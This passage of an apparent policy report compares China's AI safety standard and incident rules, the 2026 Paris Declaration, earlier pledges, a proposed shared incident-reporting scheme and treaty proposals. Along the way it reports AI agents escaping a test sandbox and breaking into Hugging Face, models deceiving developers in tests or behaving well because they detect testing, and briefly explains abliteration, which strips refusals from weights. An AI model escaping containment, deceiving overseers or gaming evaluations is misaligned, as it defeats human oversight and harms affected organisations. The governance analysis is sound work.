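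An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model could answer all 25 badly and still pass, provided it gave no more than 75 bad answers to the rest. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for insults, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, where one accurate answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

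### Political content and security

The standard counts an answer as clean if it contains none of 31 risks, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
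| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers |

Political content is concentrated in the first group. Its first three risks are subverting state power, endangering the state's security or image, and undermining national unity. Two more, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to cover political speech. European and American regulators would find the remaining groups familiar.

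None of the 31 risks concerns hacking, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. An assessor could count a recipe for nerve gas as a danger to national security or to health, but the company does not have to write any test questions about such recipes.

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, and the standard includes some requirements for security in the sense used for the ETSI standard. The company has to audit its code, look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), and monitor user input for injection attacks. It must also keep the computers it uses for training separate from those that serve the public. The standard sets no pass marks for these duties, and for most of them the assessor checks only that the right plans and records exist. The standard does not specifically address the theft of model weights.

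The 2025 standard builds on a 2024 technical document, available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which told companies to pay attention to long-term risks. These included models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

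### Four hours to report an incident

China has had general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since 1 November 2025. They cover everyone who runs a network, including AI companies, and their deadlines are among the shortest in the world. An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, has one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident to its regulator and the police. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They can send the basic facts first and add the rest later, but must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

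The duty to report begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). If a chatbot company discovers at nine in the morning that someone has copied the chats of two million users, it must tell the provincial office by one in the afternoon. California and the EU's Code both give developers much longer.

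The rules fit model theft less well. A company whose weights are copied keeps its own copy, so its direct loss is hard to determine. It might still have to report the theft if the authorities regarded the weights as important data for national security.

In China, the victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to report it if the damage was large enough. The developer whose agents escaped would have a clear duty to report only if its own systems had suffered comparable damage. The rules also cover only harm that has already occurred, so a developer would not have to report a model that deceived it during a test.

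The Interim Measures add a reporting duty specific to generative AI. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The duty therefore covers a chatbot's illegal output more clearly than an agent's escape from a sandbox.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the safety framework

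The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. In the new article, the state promises to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but the article gives developers no new duties.

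The higher fines in the amended law matter more to companies. The maximum is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which a company the size of Alibaba could easily pay. It applies to the most serious breaches, such as security failures that disable the main functions of critical infrastructure.

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document from the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The second version, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles and called for people to keep ultimate control of AI. It also warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It did not say how to measure such a capability or when a developer should stop.

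The committee published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), emphasises keeping AI "safe and controllable" but does not mention loss of control by name. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at a state institute describes a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, a CAC official concedes that China still urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards.

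### New guidelines for agents

The CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines aim to promote agents as well as regulate them, and set a target of 70% adoption in major industries by 2027. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face compulsory standards, filing and product recalls. Low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users must be able to see what an agent does and make the final decision.

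Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right rather than as one more use of a language model. But guidelines of this kind mostly instruct ministries to write rules, so their force will depend on those rules. The guidelines also treat agents as products and services, so it is doubtful whether they cover agents that a developer is still testing internally.

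None of these rules has a separate tier for frontier models. The guidelines sort agents by where people use them, and the filing rules depend on whether the public can use a service.

### The strictest disclosure rules, or content control?

China arguably already has the strictest compulsory disclosure in the world. Companies must submit documents before release, while the EU's AI Office may have to wait until afterwards for the full model report. The state also tests every service that goes through the full filing. Under Article 19, officials can ask at any time where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the company must give them technical help. More than a thousand services have gone through the filing procedure, while the American state laws cover only a few large developers.

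The opposing view is that these requirements serve mainly to control content. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang write that the Interim Measures address risks "particularly" in the safety and security of information content. The 31 risks in the national standard support this view, as does a recent inspection by the police ministry.

The ministry's cybersecurity bureau inspected filed and registered models and services during 2026 and published its findings on 6 December. Most operators still concentrated their resources on making the model "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over how data moved and who used it, according to the newspaper 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). More than 60% of the companies had problems with their training data, and over 200 AI services had not implemented the state's general cybersecurity scheme, according to the technology site IT之家's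 *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

The bureau called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". It also complained that some companies buy security equipment they never use, or adopt rules they never apply. This was unusually frank for a government, since the services had passed its own review. CSET, which translated the national standard, had already questioned how far officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

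The two views are compatible, because one concerns how much power the state has and the other what it uses that power for. Suppose a Chinese developer trained a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. If the developer used the model only internally, it would not have to file anything. If it offered the model to the public, officials would get an account without the added filters and could test the model's hacking ability, but the standard does not tell them to. If it published the weights for download without running a service, the standard would apparently not apply, because it defines a provider as someone who offers the model through an interface.

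The public learns little in either case. The CAC publishes the names and numbers of filed services but not the assessments, so outsiders can learn more about a developer's safety measures from the frameworks California requires.

### What other countries could adopt

Regulators in other countries could reuse the format of the Chinese tests, keeping the fixed sample sizes, the pass marks and the limit on needless refusals but replacing the questions. They would need a separate pass mark for each risk and, for the gravest risks, a rule that one dangerous answer means failure. The test account without filters is also worth copying, since it places almost no burden on the developer. The duties to look for backdoors and to separate computing environments already resemble parts of ETSI's standard.

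The political categories cannot become part of a common standard. Chinese testers would probably mark a model down for accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, while European testers might mark it down for refusing to. In the United States, the First Amendment would prevent the government from requiring a chatbot to protect the national image. Other countries therefore could not accept a Chinese pass as a whole, but they could recognise the results of particular parts, such as the test for backdoors.

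Exchanging the files would be harder still. Article 19 requires Chinese officials to protect state and commercial secrets, and the Interim Measures contain no equivalent of the EU rule that lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators. A list of blocked keywords is also politically sensitive because it reveals what the state does not want people to discuss.

Chinese experts are already working with foreign colleagues on the risks that the filing system neglects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) was published in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. It lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks and calls on developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds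 set in advance. The report does not represent any government's position.

Qiao and colleagues also call for joint incident reporting and for evaluations that countries can compare. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments would have little to exchange at first.

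## The Paris Declaration of November 2026: shared evaluation and incident reporting

Nine governments and nine AI companies have promised to work on joint incident reporting and comparable evaluations. Their leaders signed the text on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

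The Dutch government classes the declaration as a diplomatic statement. It has no legal force, deadlines, penalties, staff or budget. Its value therefore depends on how firmly the signatories worded each promise. In some passages they "commit" to an action, and in others they only "recognize" that one would be useful.

| Subject | What signatories promise | What they only recognise or want to explore |
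|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | All: a common framework, non-sensitive findings in a standard format, a public repository | All: the role of existing testing networks |
| Responsibility | All: strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers: disclosure of known risks, means of shutting models down | Governments: clearer liability for large-scale damage. Developers: the danger of removing safeguards, the importance of constant monitoring |
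| Information sharing | All: information sharing and early warning, in general terms. Governments: confidential channels for whistleblowers | All: a common classification of incidents, timely sharing of serious ones, a possible cooperation mechanism |

### Test results that others can compare

The common framework is meant to focus on hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The declaration does not define "frontier model", so it is unclear which models the framework would cover.

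A standard format for findings would be useful because two testers can run the same test and get scores that mean different things. If a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt reports 20%, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass reports about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The format would have to include the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

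The signatories did not say who would run the public repository. Each signatory presumably decides which of its findings are sensitive. A finding that a model can help make a pathogen is almost certainly sensitive, so the repository could end up containing mostly reassuring results. Signatories could reduce this problem by listing every evaluation they ran, including those whose results they withhold.

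The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, among them Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has no power over developers. Its members' testing bodies compare methods, run joint tests and publish what they learn.

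Singapore led one of these joint exercises, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

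The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The language model was a more reliable grader in some cases than in others. Participants concluded that translators must adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. Two governments could therefore fill in the same form for the same model and still disagree because they graded the answers differently.

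The exercise avoided the hardest part of cooperation, getting access to the models, because both were open-weight. The testers did not have to negotiate with a developer or protect its secrets. They would have to do both to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic together.

### Standards that national authorities recognise

The declaration's firmest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, including official oversight and independent evaluation. But it covers only standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. France, Finland and the Netherlands already apply the EU AI Act. The United States has no compulsory federal standard, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised little that applies there. California has a law, but its officials are not a national authority.

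Because of the word "recognized", Britain or Japan could recognise an existing text, such as ETSI's baseline, instead of writing its own, and the companies' promise would then cover it. The declaration does not oblige any government to do this.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they don't specify to whom, so a published system card would probably be enough. Their promise to support outside evaluators is much weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and has to be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, OpenAI could keep the terms it gave METR after the Hugging Face break-in.

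The shutdown mechanisms are more significant because the promise expressly covers training and internal use, where the EU and American state rules are weakest. But developers promise only to have the means to stop a model, and do not say when they would use them. OpenAI presumably had the means to end its hacking test when the June alert went off, but did not use them. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes stolen weights and models that other people have downloaded.

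Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusals by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies them and editing the weights to suppress it. Mistral publishes open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so neither company was likely to sign a ban on publishing weights.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several of these companies are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters.

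The list changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom absent. It lists ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. It also lists four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, and notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

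The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Nvidia or the major Chinese developers. None of them seems to have publicly explained why. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance wanted governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In September 2026, before the November declaration, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, described President Trump as caring only about beating China, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

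China signed the 2025 summit's statement, so it does not avoid such texts on principle. The missing American companies don't either, since Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord* lists Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signatories of the September accord in Washington. These companies may prefer pledges that do not mention foreign authorities' standards. Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code.

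Britain signed the new declaration after refusing to sign the 2025 text. A government spokesman said the earlier text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out some "harder questions" on national security, according to DW. The new declaration addresses part of that complaint by covering hacking, weapons and loss of control. Britain's signature also matters more than most because its AI Security Institute has the staff to test frontier models.

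The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limit on risk, so a signatory could keep its promises while releasing a model that the others considered too dangerous.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The declaration builds on a two-page appeal that Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. A day later the number of countries was 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). No companies signed the appeal, though the heads of several asked the United Nations for regulation that week, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

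The Call is stricter than the Paris text. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It also asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The Paris signatories agreed to outside evaluation only where appropriate, and they recognised the value of shared reporting without committing to it. The Paris text is probably weaker largely because companies signed it.

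Only five of the Call's original countries are among the nine in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Singapore, Australia and the Commission are not on the Paris list. France had not signed the Call at its launch, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

### Earlier pledges, and how far companies kept them

International AI pledges of this kind began with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The signatories included the United States and China. The declaration placed few demands on companies, and it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it.

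The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were much more specific. Companies promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed that this summit would define red lines for AI. But by the time it met, France had changed its theme from safety to adoption, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains.

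By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. The eight without one included Mistral, which has now signed in Paris. The frameworks were weak and received low grades from Stelling and colleagues. Four leading developers have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing a detailed safety report at the same time. The company said it was honouring its commitments. Outsiders could still count how many companies had complied with the Seoul text because it set a date and required a document, but they will not be able to do this for the Paris framework until the signatories set a date.

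The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a voluntary framework for reporting on how companies apply the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 20 reports, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese telecommunications and IT companies.

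Companies answer the same questions, so their reports are easier to compare than system cards. But the questions are about practices, so a company can describe a large testing programme without giving any results. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Political support also seems to be fading. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

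The newest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III brought developers and others together in 2026. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The ten principles cover human control, fairness, human dignity and the environment, and developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

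LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding. Even if they are, they would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would first have to decide how to measure honesty by design. They do show that Google will sign a general safety statement outside the United States.

### What a shared incident scheme would need

The Paris text is most cautious about incident sharing. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on a classification of incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They could draw on existing laws, but the events that count as incidents would differ from law to law.

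**Definitions.** The EU's Code and the American state laws differ on whether developers must report a theft of weights if nobody is hurt. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A shared scheme needs to cover both, because the declaration also mentions "precursor signals of serious harm". The scheme should rely on facts an investigator can observe, such as whether a model entered a system without permission, rather than on whether the model meant to deceive its developer, which is much harder to establish.

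The scheme also needs a rule for counting incidents. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face case, and investigators could call that one incident or 1,200. The simplest rule would be to count events with the same cause as one incident and report the number of agents and victims separately. California alleges a gap between OpenAI's private and public counts of its losses of control. Without a counting rule, outsiders can't tell how much of the alleged gap reflects concealment rather than different ways of counting.

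**Severity levels.** Nuclear regulators have for decades rated events on a common scale from 1 to 7. An event can reach level 3 because several layers of protection failed, even if no radiation escaped. An AI scale could treat near misses the same way. The levels below are illustrative, but every deadline comes from an existing EU or US state rule.

| Level | What happened | Example | First report within |
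|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model got past a restriction without known damage | A test agent reaches the internet | 15 days |
| 2 | A model or an intruder compromised the developer's own systems | Agents run commands on research computers | 5 days |
| 3 | Someone stole the weights, or a model broke into another organisation | The Hugging Face break-in | 72 hours |
| 4 | People died or were in imminent danger | A model disables a hospital's network | 24 hours |

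Under this scale, OpenAI would have had to report the forbidden internet access of late May 2026 by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An official might have overlooked the report, especially if developers were sending dozens like it. But a regulator with similar reports from several companies could have seen a pattern that no single developer could see.

American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing anything. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported this way. AI developers might similarly report more near misses if prosecutors could not use the report itself against them. The protection should not extend to the underlying conduct, or a company could avoid liability for a disaster by reporting it promptly.

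National cybersecurity response teams are probably the best place to send a first report, since they already handle urgent warnings and the declaration proposes building on such arrangements. They could then ask the testing institutes to work out why a model behaved as it did. Employees need a separate channel that doesn't pass through their company. Governments have made a firm promise on this, covering "employees and other relevant stakeholders", a wider group than the safety staff whom California's special rules protect.

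**Onward sharing.** A company will hesitate to tell Paris something if Paris may pass it on to a rival's government. Cybersecurity teams deal with this by marking each message with a colour. Red means only the named recipients may see it, amber limits it to people who need to know, green allows sharing within the professional community, and clear allows publication. An AI scheme could use the same labels, with an exception that lets a government warn people in imminent danger without the sender's consent.

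Dividing each report into two parts would also help. Technical traces, such as network addresses and account names, would go at once to any organisation that might be a victim. The developer's name and its explanation of the cause could follow, to fewer people. A shared file of traces might have saved most of the four days between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

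Governments could themselves block information sharing. An intelligence service that learns of a new way to break into computers may want to keep it secret and use it. The rules would therefore have to specify how long a government may delay a warning and who reviews that decision.

A scheme limited to the Paris signatories would miss incidents at Google, Meta and xAI unless these companies reported voluntarily or another government passed the information on. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Google, Meta and Amazon, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. Governments could narrow the gap by asking them to send the most serious warnings to the shared channel as well.

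## Treaty proposals: making standards binding across borders

Google, Meta and xAI could stay out of the Paris Declaration because it applies only to those who sign it. A treaty could bind such companies through the laws of the states that join it. No treaty yet sets security or disclosure rules for frontier models. One general treaty on AI exists, and researchers have drafted several stricter ones.

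### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold and does not mention frontier models or the theft of model weights.

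States that join must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before anyone first uses a system and after significant changes. Each state must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. It must give an independent body the power and resources to oversee compliance.

The convention places few direct obligations on developers. Each state must ensure that authorised bodies receive relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. Each state also reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. States exchange information about risks, including risks from research and the private sector, but only "as appropriate". The convention sets no penalty for states that break its rules, and states settle disputes by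 negotiation.

The convention applies in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

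States need not apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies regardless of who carries out the activity. A private developer working for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt too. The article also criticises the unclear rules for companies, which build and deploy much of the world's AI.

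Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might therefore not be exempt, if the agents could have reached people's private data. The duty to exchange information applies even to exempt research.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. If the fourth arrived on 20 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified. China has not signed, and could join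 later only by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. The scheme would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for AI that could endanger public safety.
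2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator.
3. The organisation checks the state's laws and regulator and, if they are good enough, certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them AI chips.
5. A country that doesn't enforce these trade bans can lose its own certificate.

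The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country is tempted to keep trading and leave the punishment to others. Under this step, a country that kept trading would risk its own access to the market, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a separate body, works against money laundering.

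| System | What the international body checks | What a country risks if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation (ICAO) | Whether the national authority can license and inspect airlines properly | Other countries can restrict its airlines; the United States stops them from adding routes |
| Shipping (IMO) | Whether the country enforces the rules on ships that fly its flag | Foreign ports inspect its ships more often and detain unsafe ones |
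| Money laundering (FATF) | Whether its laws and supervisors work in practice | A public listing, after which foreign banks examine its business closely or refuse it |

These bodies cannot send police into a country, so their influence depends on airports, ports and banks elsewhere. FATF has no founding treaty. The G7 countries and a few partners started it in 1989, and countries around the world now follow its standards because their banks need foreign business. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest that a small group of states could start the AI scheme and admit others later.

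Developers would disclose their training plans, test results and security measures to their own regulator, much as they do under the EU's AI Act. The international organisation would mainly check how well each regulator worked. The design's main attraction for countries with frontier developers is that foreign officials would not need to see a model or its weights. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

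A state could cheat by keeping strict laws on paper while telling its regulator to enforce them leniently against a favoured company. The company would save time and money, and the country would keep its access to foreign markets until an audit exposed the arrangement. Suppose, hypothetically, that the favour is worth $50 billion to the country and losing its certificate would cost $200 billion. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. The scheme would therefore be a stronger deterrent for a country that depends on trade in AI than for one with its own chips and a huge home market, which would lose less without a certificate.

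A government could also avoid the rules legally by moving a project to its defence ministry, because the scheme covers only civilian AI. It excludes what a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that companies lead the field and that arms control would take longer.

The import ban would probably work for online AI services and for products that contain a model, but hardly at all for goods that someone designed with AI's help. A customs officer inspecting a brake pad can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design it.

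Some evidence supports relying on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Many other treaties have failed to achieve their aims.

### A treaty with the power to pause development

Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. With Martin, they reviewed the proposals for international agreements published since 2023 and then wrote their own.

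Most proposals would use training compute as a first filter and revise the threshold regularly. They would require both tests of the model and outside checks on how a developer protects its systems and manages risk, similar to inspections at nuclear plants.

The proposals set different thresholds, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest equals the EU's threshold and is below the 10²⁶ used in most American state laws. Some proposals have a single threshold, while others add a second, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and sometimes a third, above which nobody could. The campaigner Tolga Bilge, for example, would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and ban those above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

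Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Righetti expects that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. He points out that if a model fails a test of biology questions, that is good evidence that it cannot help with such a weapon, but a pass is only weak evidence that it can.

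Some researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible soon. Klein and Patrick, among others, would strengthen the existing mix of standards bodies, summits and voluntary codes. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, like the UN's 1992 climate convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols later.

Scholefield and colleagues want a binding treaty that covers civilian and military models and includes both the United States and China. They call it "conditional" because development above the threshold could continue only while the risks remained acceptable. If a company rented 50,000 chips for a new model, the cloud provider would identify its customer and report the computing power used. A government testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would examine the model at set intervals during training. Accredited private auditors would inspect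 the company's security and how it manages risk. If the testing body were not convinced the risks were acceptable, the state would have to halt the project.

The testers would get "grey-box" or "white-box" access, so they could look inside the model as well as ask it questions. With the fullest access, they could read the weights, follow the model's internal activity and retrain it. The institute could also demand a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are below a set limit. Private auditors would see documents and procedures, while another authority would receive the cloud companies' data.

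Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may have to accept one another's results, because a country is unlikely to give foreign testers deep access to its best models. This creates the main opportunity for cheating, since a government could press its own institute to pass a national champion, which would keep training while its foreign competitors waited. Reports that staff at the American institute have had to answer informally to a White House office give this worry some basis. At the time of the review, China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work.

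The power to pause also depends on tests that do not exist yet. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. An institute that demanded proof of safety could therefore approve almost nothing. If it accepted the absence of bad results instead, it might approve a dangerous model that had behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Security audits do not have this problem, so states could introduce them first.

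### A cap on large training runs

A ban above a fixed threshold avoids this judgement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out such a ban as a complete treaty, partly modelled on those against nuclear and chemical weapons. States would prohibit all civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, regardless of the computing power used.

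Each state would report the size and location of its large concentrations of AI chips to international authorities. Developers would have to share evidence of dangerous capabilities or suspected violations through a special channel, and leaders would have a hotline. States would regularly test whether they could stop a training run or cut off access to a model. They would also negotiate to create an agency that could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

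The draft is weak on enforcement. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action, including action against themselves. States that join the treaty would settle disputes about it by consultation. The draft leaves the rules for inspections to later talks.

The cap would also apply to existing models, because it prohibits possessing or using a system above 10²⁴ operations as well as building one. The leading models are now well above that limit, so governments would have to withdraw products that people use every day.

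The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a more detailed plan in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and leave current AI services available. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which date from 2022, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. The plan also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

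The ban on research addresses a weakness of any cap on computing power. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce the same ability as one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. A fixed cap would therefore allow increasingly capable models. But a ban on research needs far more intrusive monitoring than counting chips does, because a few people can develop an idea on a whiteboard.

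A state gains more from breaking a cap than from breaking the rules of a certification scheme, because even a slow secret project can take the lead if everyone else has stopped. The threat of losing trade may not deter a government that expects such a project to give it a decisive military advantage.

### Where Chinese and Western scientists agree

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of leading scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their statements do not bind any government, but they show which treaty terms experts on both sides could support.

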